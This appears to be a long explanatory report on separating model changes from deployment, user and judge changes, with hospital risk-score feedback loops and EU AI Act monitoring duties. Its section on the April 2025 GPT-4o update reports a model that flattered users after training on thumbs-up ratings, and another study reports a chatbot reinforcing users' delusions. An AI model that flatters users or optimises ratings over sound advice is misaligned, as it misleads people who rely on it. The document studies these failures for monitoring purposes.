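| System instructions | Someone deletes the line that tells the assistant to recommend opening the chart |
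| Memory and tools | The assistant starts quoting the chart, so nurses don't need to open it |
| Interface defaults | The "accept" button now comes already selected |
| Users | Agency nurses, who check less, work more of the shifts |
| Tasks | Nurses ask more about meal times and less about drug doses |
| Classifier | The model that labels the log starts counting "thanks" as acceptance |

Of the changes in the table, only new weights produce a different model. A new classifier affects only the measurement. The other seven rows are deployment changes, which alter the setting in which the same model operates.

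An assistant's outputs alone can't always show whether its provider changed the model's weights or the serving software, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. A language model gives each possible next word w a probability P(w), and software on the server can multiply each probability by a factor before it picks a word. If the factor is Q(w)/P(w), users get words with probabilities Q(w), just as they would from a different model with those probabilities. This works as long as Q includes no word that the original model would never choose. The provider's record of its changes could show whether the weights or the software changed.

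Even a provider can take weeks to work out whether a problem comes from the model or from the product around it. Users of Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks in the spring of 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the weights had not changed, and three separate changes to the product caused the problems. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface sometimes seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 26 March, it introduced a caching bug, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports. On 16 April, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which, combined with other instructions, made the code worse. Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April.

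Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty with three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025. Anyone who compared users' habits in February and April 2026 could easily have mistaken the effects of the product changes for a change in the users.

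### The same model name a year later

People outside the provider often rely on a model's name to tell whether it has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how reliable this is. In the test, models chose how much money, if any, to put into a startup, while only the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran it in September 2025 and tried to repeat it a year later. Of the four original models, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and through the same service.

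That name refers to a dated version, which is meant to stay the same, and the prompts were identical byte for byte. The model gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than others in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. The 0.30 advantage that founders with French names had over white Americans disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects showed a clear change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005), though no single effect passed the strictest test. When Facchini ran the model again five weeks later, the elite advantage was 0.38, almost the same as in September. That suggests the change over the year was more than noise, but one repeat isn't enough to measure how much the results normally vary.

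Facchini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had swapped the model or changed how it served the model. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of the same model. Other providers openly redirect requests from one model to another. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the redirect in its changelog but doesn't mention it in the model's responses. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model.

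A smaller test found a much sharper change in two months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. It compared results from October 2025 with those of an earlier project that had used the same opening prompts in August. In August, the ChatGPT-5 model in OpenAI's API showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly level, so a change in the grading or in the simulated user is an unlikely explanation. The ChatGPT-5 model's name ended in "latest", which allowed OpenAI to update the model without changing the name, so a monitor who had recorded only the name would have had no sign of an update.

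*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The June version of GPT-4 was much worse than the March version at judging whether a number was prime, and less of its code ran as written. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the primality test were prime. When they added 500 non-primes, they found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. Always guessing "prime" scores 100% on a test made up only of primes, but a balanced test would have given both versions about 50%. The code test had a similar flaw, because it counted code as a failure if the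 model added explanatory text around it.

The objection is right about ability, but people monitoring use still need to know about changes in behaviour. A hospital that pastes an assistant's output straight into another program will have a problem if extra text appears, however capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a popular explanation for the complaints about GPT-4 that doesn't require the model to have changed, which is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more.

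### Rerunning old questions

The simplest way to detect an unannounced update is to send the same prompts on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with GPT-3.5, asking the same 1,000 questions three times a day. Changes in users or their tasks can't affect the results, because the questions stay the same. But a fixed set of questions also can't show how the system handles questions people have only recently started to ask.

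The questions also need to go through the same product people use. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as it did through the API. A test through the API would miss whatever caused that difference and any later changes to it.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found 2.8% and 7.0% disagreement between repeated answers from the same model version. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance. For example, if an assistant gets 10% of 1,000 questions wrong, the error rates of two runs could easily differ by up to about 2.6 percentage points without any change in the system.

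A rerun can miss a change in the weights if it tests the model in only one setting. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A hospital that tested such a model with reasoning on, then switched reasoning off to save money, would see a problem its tests had missed.

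Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This should rule out changed weights as a cause of different behavior, but the other layers can still change. Of the providers Facchini studied, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a pinned model will stay the same, though the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI and Mistral both state a notice period of six months but gave only three months for the models in the study. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has much more control, since nobody else can change or withdraw it.

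Replaying old inputs tests a system on questions that people really asked. The hospital could send January's questions to June's system and, if the old version is still available, June's questions to January's system. Suppose experts then find these shares of wrong answers.

| | January's system | June's system |
|---|---|---|
| January's questions | 10% | 8% |
| June's questions | 15% | 12% |

Errors in the log would rise from 10% to 12% because the questions got harder, even though June's system is better on both sets. To find this out, the hospital would have to restore the patient records as they were when each nurse asked. Otherwise, the assistant would look up the wrong risk score.

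Replay works less well for long conversations. A nurse's second message in January responded to the system's first answer, and it may make no sense if June's system answers the first message differently. Replay also can't show whether the nurse would have checked the new answer, so it can test the system but not how people use it.

### Giving the new version to only some users

A randomised rollout can measure how the new version changes what people do. The hospital would give the new version to a random half of its wards and keep the rest on the old one. Both halves would have similar users and tasks, and the same season and classifier, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from the new version. Each ward should switch as a whole, because nurses who have the new version could share advice that affects how their colleagues use the old one.

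The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed with the new version. If the hospital also changed the instructions and the screen layout, it wouldn't know which of the changes mattered. It could find out by giving some wards only the new model and others only the new layout, but it would need more wards.

In a staggered rollout, every ward eventually gets the new version, but in random order. This is easier to justify to staff who want the new version, and it lets the hospital compare early wards with later ones. If the keenest wards go first, the comparison will mix the effect of the new version with the effect of keenness. Once the last ward has switched, the hospital has no ward on the old version to compare with, so it may miss habits that take a year to form.

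The hospital could instead keep a small random group of wards on the old version for that year. Suppose unchecked acceptance rose from 80% to 88% on wards with the new version and from 80% to 87% on wards with the old one. The new version would account for only about 1 percentage point of the rise, and something that affected both groups would account for the other 7. This comparison would not reveal a server fault that affected both groups equally, so the hospital would still need reruns to find it. Keeping some wards on the old version is also harder to justify ethically if the new one is safer.

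### Checking whether the judge changed

Many of these comparisons rely on a classifier or "judge" model to score outputs or conversations, and the judge can change too. In an audit of software that writes clinical notes, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0% (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*).

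A provider can check whether a change in its judge explains a trend by rescoring old transcripts with the current judge. Suppose the provider reported signs of emotional dependence in 2% of conversations in January and 3% in June. If June's judge also finds 3% in January's transcripts, the apparent rise probably came from the judge, since neither users nor the chatbot can affect transcripts that are already fixed. But the provider must have kept the transcripts, and rescoring can't show which judge was right. It may also miss a judge that has started to misclassify only new kinds of conversation.

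A judge's constant bias matters less in before-and-after comparisons, but Kaplan notes that the judge will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for monitoring the judge continuously. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases, called anchors. As the judge scores new outputs from the product, it also rescores a random anchor at regular intervals, such as every five outputs. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

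Li's alarm works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each anchor multiplies it by

e = 1 + λ(q − g),

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from past results. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second one bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, e averages 1, so the money has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often someone looks. Li raises the threshold to allow for running several bets at once.

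A separate alarm goes off when the product's scores fall. If only that alarm goes off, the method treats the product as the cause. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the method treats the judge as the cause.

Li simulated monitoring with two existing collections of human-rated text and made two real changes to the judge. The table shows how often the method, using 200 anchors, correctly identified the judge as the cause.

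| Change to the judge | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A newer, more lenient model | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| A stricter instruction | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

The method never attributed the newer judge model's effect to the product, partly because that judge was lenient, which raises scores, and the product alarm reacts only to falls. The stricter instruction was a harder test because it lowered a healthy product's scores. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test every time a score arrives raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's anchor alarm.

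The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 outputs, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 chatbot runs where only the judge had changed. It also detected a real fall in the quality of the chatbot's replies in only 41 of 60 runs. When both the product and the judge change, as they did in half of the runs with the stricter instruction, the method is designed to identify the judge as the cause. A team that gets this result should repair or replace the judge and score the product again before assuming that the product is fine.

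Anchors can also go out of date. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having clinicians review fresh cases as well, because fixed cases can't show whether the judge is reliable on today's patients. Li tested the method on scores for text quality, but a provider could also use it with a classifier that detects user behaviour, such as whether users accepted an answer. People would first have to label a few hundred conversations.

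### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already had some of these tests in place in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that offline tests, which run sets of questions before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive.

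The A/B test may well have correctly measured its outcomes, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. But people often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could do well on these measures, and OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

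The ratings had another weakness, because they also served as a reward in training the updated model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to score well on those ratings whether or not its advice is good. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn of the same problem with AI judges. A team that uses a judge's scores to choose or train a system needs independent evidence that the system has improved.

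OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT's users and their questions are very unlikely to have changed enough over one weekend to explain the problem, so the update is by far the most likely cause.

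It is less certain which part of the update was responsible. The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but calls this an early assessment. OpenAI could test it by training a version with each of the eight possible combinations of these three changes and measuring the sycophancy of each version. OpenAI mentions no such experiment in its account.

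People's use of ChatGPT had also changed, though over a longer period. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery probably does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a partner than to someone looking for a recipe. The harm from the update therefore depended on both the model and how people used it.

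### When a new model changes how people use it

A changed model is hardest to separate from a changed deployment when the model causes the change in use. Suppose the hospital's new assistant makes half as many mistakes as the old one, and nurses respond by checking its answers less often. For simplicity, assume that they check right and wrong answers equally often and that a check catches every error.

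| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10% | 5% |
| Answers that nurses act on without checking | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong answers acted on, per 1,000 answers | 30 | 35 |

The more accurate model leads to 5 more errors per 1,000 answers. Any split of this into a benefit from the model and a harm from careless nurses depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the model first, with checking at its old level, removes 15 errors, and the drop in checking then adds 20. Changing the checking first adds 40 errors, and the better model then removes 35. The midpoint method used for mix effects would give −25 for the model and +30 for checking, but only as a compromise between the two orders. It would also treat the drop in checking as separate from the new model, which caused it.

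A randomised rollout still identifies the total effect, which is

average outcome with the new version − average outcome with the old version.

Because wards get the new version at random, the difference between the two groups estimates this effect, including any change in how nurses check answers. Here the difference is 5 more errors per 1,000 answers, however one divides it. The hospital can use that figure to decide whether to keep the new version, provided the trial lasts long enough for new habits to form.

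The hospital could learn more by also choosing, at random, some of the wards with each version and requiring nurses there to open the chart before accepting any answer. This would show how much the new model helps when everyone checks, and how much a checking rule helps with each model. It wouldn't recover the missing "model share", because nurses who have to check may do so less carefully than nurses who choose to.

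The total effect also depends on whether the hospital counts errors per answer or per shift. A better assistant may attract more questions, say 14 per shift instead of 10. Errors acted on would then rise from 30 to 49 per 100 shifts, a much larger increase than in the rate per 1,000 answers. The extra questions may also bring benefits, so the hospital should also compare patients' outcomes on the two groups of wards. Outcomes are harder to use for checking a risk score's accuracy, because a nurse who acts on a warning may prevent the event it predicted.

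## When acting on a prediction changes the data used to check it

A nurse who responds to a high risk score may stop the patient from getting worse. The hospital's records will then contain a warning with no deterioration after it, just as they would for a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would get worse if nobody acted on the score. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table compares the records under three responses from staff.

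| | Staff ignore the flags | Staff prevent half of the flagged cases | Staff prevent all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get worse | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who get worse | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Share of flags that look right | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of observed cases that look caught | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

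The model is the same in all three columns, but if staff responded perfectly, its measured AUC would fall below 0.5, the AUC of a coin toss.

A model can therefore seem to be getting worse when staff are using it better. If staff prevented a quarter of the correctly flagged cases in the first year and half of them in the third, the share of flags that look right would fall from 30% to 20%. If nurses then tired of the alerts and stopped responding, the share would climb back to 40%, and the hospital might conclude that the model had improved.

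Flags and outcomes alone can't show which explanation is right. The middle column would look the same if only 60 patients were ever going to get worse and a poorer model had flagged 40 of them. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) mentions a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose flags were right less often over time. The model may have become less accurate, but successful treatment would also lower the share of flags that proved right.

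In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) made the general argument that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting the model to newer data may not be the best response, and proposed including the treatments in the model.

### Retraining on prevented events

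Suppose the software raises an alert when a patient's predicted risk is above 30%. In the middle column, 20% of flagged patients got worse, so a model retrained on those records would learn that such patients have a 20% risk and stop flagging them. Without the warning, 80 of 200 such patients could get worse. If staff had prevented 95% of the deteriorations among flagged patients, only 2% of those patients would have got worse, compared with 2.5% of the others, and the retrained model would rate the sickest patients as safer than the rest.

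*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) uses a pneumonia model as a warning. The model was meant to identify patients whose risk of dying was low enough for treatment at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that had kept their risk low.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated repeated use of such models in intensive care. According to HealthDay, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag.) A mortality model built after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury lost 8 to 15%. Using one model can therefore make a new one less specific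 before anyone has acted on the new model's predictions.

Retraining isn't always harmful. *From model failure to system harm* also cites a study of kidney injury prediction in which updating the model could improve its performance. Retraining on new data may help if the patients or the equipment have changed, but the hospital first has to find out whether the data changed for that reason or because staff acted on the model's predictions.

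### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Feedback can also make a harmful use of a model look successful. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help more, and their early deaths then appear to confirm the model's predictions.

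Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours, and used to give them all radiotherapy. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without it. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 more patients in the fast-growing group die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the groups has widened.

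Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in ordinary circumstances. If a treatment harms nobody and doctors give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC will stay the same or rise, however accurate it was at first. If everyone used to get the treatment, patients who would have benefited but no longer get it are worse off.

The hospital's risk score is the opposite case, because staff act on the patients predicted to do worst. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, if nobody was acting before the score was introduced, a falling AUC means the new policy helped patients and a rising AUC means it harmed them. By that reasoning, the fall from 0.83 to 0.75 means the policy helped.

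They also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it to choose treatments, using it has not changed outcomes, so a hospital would be wrong to treat stable calibration as proof of success. On the ward, if 40% of flagged patients got worse before staff responded to flags and 40% still do, the response isn't working.

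The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature, an unchanged mix of patients and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Most wards already treat some but not all patients, so a hospital can't infer benefit or harm directly from its AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares outcomes between the two groups' patients. Like the randomised rollout of a new version, this would show whether using the model helps. The hospital would still need another method to tell whether the predictions were getting worse.

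### Recording what staff did

To check the predictions, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened to flagged patients if nobody had acted. It can start by recording who received extra care. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* also concludes from the simulations that hospitals need to track which patients the predictions affected.

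Checking predictions only against untreated patients, whose outcomes no one altered, can mislead because staff don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose half of the 200 flagged patients look ill and staff treat most of those.

| Flagged patients | Number | Would get worse without treatment | Left untreated | Untreated who get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 100 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Look well | 100 | 20 | 80 | 16 |

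Of the 100 untreated patients, 28 get worse, so the flags seem to be right 28% of the time instead of 40%. The hospital can correct this by weighting, counting each untreated patient who looks ill as 5 patients (100 ÷ 20) and each who looks well as 1.25 (100 ÷ 80). The weighted number who get worse is 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 of 200, or 40%.

The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If nobody recorded who looked ill, the hospital can't calculate the weights. The correction also requires some patients of each kind to have gone untreated. If staff treated 99 of the 100 patients who looked ill, the estimate would depend heavily on the one they didn't treat. If they treated all 100, there would be no untreated patients in that group to weight. This problem is more likely when the model is accurate, because staff have more reason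 to follow it.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, built such weights into a continuous alarm. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days, where a clinician can book a follow-up appointment to prevent one. To check predictions for patients without an appointment, the alarm adds up, over flagged patients,

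c − yᵢ/pᵢ,

where c is the lowest acceptable share of right flags, pᵢ is the probability that a patient like patient i gets no appointment, and yᵢ is 1 if patient i had no appointment and returned to hospital, and 0 otherwise. If the true share of right flags is c, the terms average zero. If it drops below c, the sum tends to grow, and the alarm goes off once the sum from any starting point passes a set limit.

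In simulations, an alarm that did not account for treatment was erratic. It went off fastest when the model failed for all patients, but only because the apparent share of correct flags had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the alarms that corrected for treatment, the most sensitive tested for subgroups in which predictions were more extreme than the real risk. This alarm doesn't need weights, so it can be used for groups in which nearly everyone gets treated, but with ordinary records it still depends on the assumption that nothing important is missing. It can also go off because of a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

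Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, already includes blood pressure medicine as an input. When van Geloven and colleagues applied it to an example patient, a 75-year-old woman who smokes, her predicted five-year risk was 15% if she took the medicine and 11% if she didn't. Her predicted risk is higher with the medicine because people who take it tend to have had high blood pressure for longer, which the model doesn't fully record, not because the medicine raises risk. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment, using methods that account for why earlier patients received treatment.

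### Watching untreated patients for a change

A hospital that never recorded who looked ill could still monitor the uncorrected figure of 28%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that untreated patients can reveal a change even when they aren't typical, provided that their rate differs by a constant amount from the rate among all patients with the same predicted risk. Here the difference is 12 percentage points, so if it stayed constant, a fall from 28% to 20% would mean that the true figure had fallen from 40% to 32%.

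Changes in reliance can easily break that assumption. If staff began treating 95 of the patients who looked ill instead of 80, only 19 of the 85 untreated patients would get worse. The figure would fall to 22% even though the model performed as well as before. In the researchers' worst simulated case, where clinicians changed whom they treated just as the model failed, the chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%. The researchers think this coincidence is unlikely, but clinicians who notice that a model is failing have good reason to start treating patients differently.

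Heavy reliance on a model can also delay detection of its failures. In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model failed mainly for the highest-risk patients, so few of them went untreated that detection took much longer than when clinicians relied less on the score. When the failure affected low-risk patients just as much, reliance made little difference to detection time.

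The method has also worked on real surgical records, where it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery and had not been updated. A continually retrained version of the calculator stayed well calibrated.

### Withholding some alerts at random

If the hospital randomly hid some alerts, it would not have to guess why staff treated one patient and not another. If it hid 40 of the 200 alerts, about 16 of those 40 patients would get worse, which gives the correct rate of 40%. But with so few patients, chance could move the estimate by about 15 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 370 hidden alerts. Since staff prevent 20 cases for every 100 alerts, about 74 patients would get worse because their alerts were hidden.

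Withholding a warning is very hard to justify when the warning is known to work. It is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the response helps, or when there isn't enough of it for everyone. If a hospital had follow-up appointments for only half of its flagged patients, allocating them by lottery would be fair and would also produce the data needed to check the predictions. The hospital could also hide alerts only for scores just above the threshold, where a missed alert would do the least harm, but it would then learn nothing about patients with the highest scores.

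Randomising doesn't always speed up detection. In the 2023 simulations, randomising who got an appointment sped up detection when the model had become wrong about patients who got one. It slowed detection when the model had become wrong about patients who didn't, because ordinary practice already left more people without an appointment than randomising did.

### Measures that treatment doesn't alter

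The hospital can learn something from the 800 unflagged patients without withholding care from anyone. If 40 of them got worse instead of 20, the model might be missing more cases. Nurses might also have started skipping checks on patients without a flag, so the hospital would have to investigate both possibilities. Tracking unflagged patients can't reveal a rise in false alarms.

AI that looks for something already present is easier to check than AI that predicts the future. Treating a tumour next month doesn't change whether it was visible on today's scan. The AI can still affect the evidence, because doctors may order a biopsy only for patients it flags, which leaves its misses undiscovered. It can also influence the experts whose answers are used to check it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of breast scans in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.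 Reviewers should therefore judge a random sample of scans, including unflagged ones, without seeing the AI's answer.

Some monitoring doesn't wait for outcomes. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that signals when confidence in an AI's result is low. Later treatment can't affect the signal because it is given at the time of the prediction, but a result can still be wrong when confidence in it is high.

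### What statistical tests can detect

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. It cites a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

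Their proposal starts by testing whether the data have changed. A test of the inputs, such as patients' ages and blood pressure, needs no outcomes. A further test looks for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If either finds a change, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after. Another test checks whether errors have become concentrated in certain kinds of patients, which can reveal a problem that the average conceals. These tests lose power when there are many inputs and few patients, and gradual changes are difficult to detect.

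On the ward, the tests would give a correct but misleading result. The inputs haven't changed, but the share of flags that look right has fallen from 40% to 20%. With 200 flags in each period, a fall this large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The relationship between readings and outcomes has changed because staff now intervene. The tests' guaranteed false-alarm rate limits only mistakes due to chance, so it doesn't protect against mistakes about the cause. The proposal's next step, recalibrating the model for the affected patients, could make it rate them as safe.

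Dolin and colleagues also want to reduce the number of labels, or correct answers, that a hospital has to collect. The hospital could ask experts to label the most informative cases, or use a quicker substitute such as a laboratory result. This could save a lot of work in checking an AI that reads scans. If staff treated a patient in time, however, the missing label is what would have happened without treatment, which no expert can look up.

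They leave causal analysis to future work and recommend that hospitals also track treatments and patients' outcomes. On the ward, those records would show that staff had begun treating flagged patients and that total cases had fallen from 100 to 60. Prevention would then be a more likely explanation than a failing model, but the hospital would still have to check whether its patients had been healthier.

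## Monitoring duties for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not currently require a hospital to record treatments and outcomes to find out why its AI system's flags seem less accurate. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. The hospital will then have to monitor the system and inform the provider, and the provider will have to analyse data from all its customers and use the results in its next assessment of the system's risks. It is less clear whether either of them will have to find out how nurses use the system's score.

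The hospital's risk score would probably count as high-risk, because EU law bars companies from selling most software that guides treatment until an outside body has assessed it.

### From the ward to the provider and back

Article 26(5) requires a hospital, as the deployer, to monitor how a high-risk AI system operates, with the instructions for use as its guide. The hospital must also inform the provider where that is relevant. The provider writes those instructions, so it decides much of what the hospital has to watch. For example, the instructions might require an audit of 300 of the system's scores every quarter, which could reveal that nurses accepted 60% of wrong scores in the third year, up from 30% in the first. If the instructions mention only server faults, the hospital could arguably comply without ever learning of that increase.

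If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for products on sale. This duty may not apply if the instructions tell nurses to examine each patient before acting on a score and the nurses skip the examination, because they aren't using the system as instructed. The hospital would be breaking other rules, which require it to ensure that staff follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither of those rules requires it to tell a regulator about the skipped examinations.

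Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. The provider can compare hospitals, which no single hospital can do. If over-reliance rose at one hospital out of thirty, the cause is probably local, such as more agency staff, but if it rose at nearly all of them, the software's design is a more likely cause.

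To make that comparison, the provider needs to know what nurses did after seeing a score, and much of that information is in the hospitals' records. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige a hospital to hand them over, so the provider will probably have to ask for them in its contracts with hospitals. In contrast, the amended Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. That agreement could require the supplier to announce every change to the model, which would make it much easier to rule the model out as a cause.

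When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and some other cases. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

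The general rule applies to serious incidents, defined as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Because the definition includes indirect harm, it can cover harm that results from a person relying on a system's output. If an ambulance service's software for ranking emergency calls wrongly gives a heart attack low priority, a dispatcher accepts the ranking and the caller dies, the provider should report the death even though a human made the decision. The case is less clear if the ranking was right and the dispatcher misread it. Nothing malfunctioned, but the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so there is a good argument for reporting that death too.

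The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. The reports may work for a fault that injures people in several cities, but they work less well for a slow decline in checking, because nobody has to report the decline until it contributes to serious harm. The Commission had not published the final guidance by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

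After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for monitoring how people use AI systems. For example, if a provider changed a dispatch system's display after an incident, that could make it impossible to tell whether the display or the dispatcher was at fault.

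As part of its risk management, the provider must evaluate risks that emerge from the monitoring data (Article 9(2)(c)). It may then have to change the design, improve the instructions or train customers' staff. But Article 9(3) limits this to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider can fix the problem if nurses over-rely on the score because the screen displays "high risk" instead of "20 in 100", but probably not if they do so because one nurse covers two wards at night. The provider therefore has to know why reliance changed, not just whether it did.

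### Whether the provider has to monitor reliance

A provider that wanted to do as little monitoring as possible could interpret "performance" narrowly. The Act defines it as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the provider could argue that this ability is a property of the software. By that argument, performance hasn't changed as long as the same readings produce equally accurate scores, regardless of what the nurses do.

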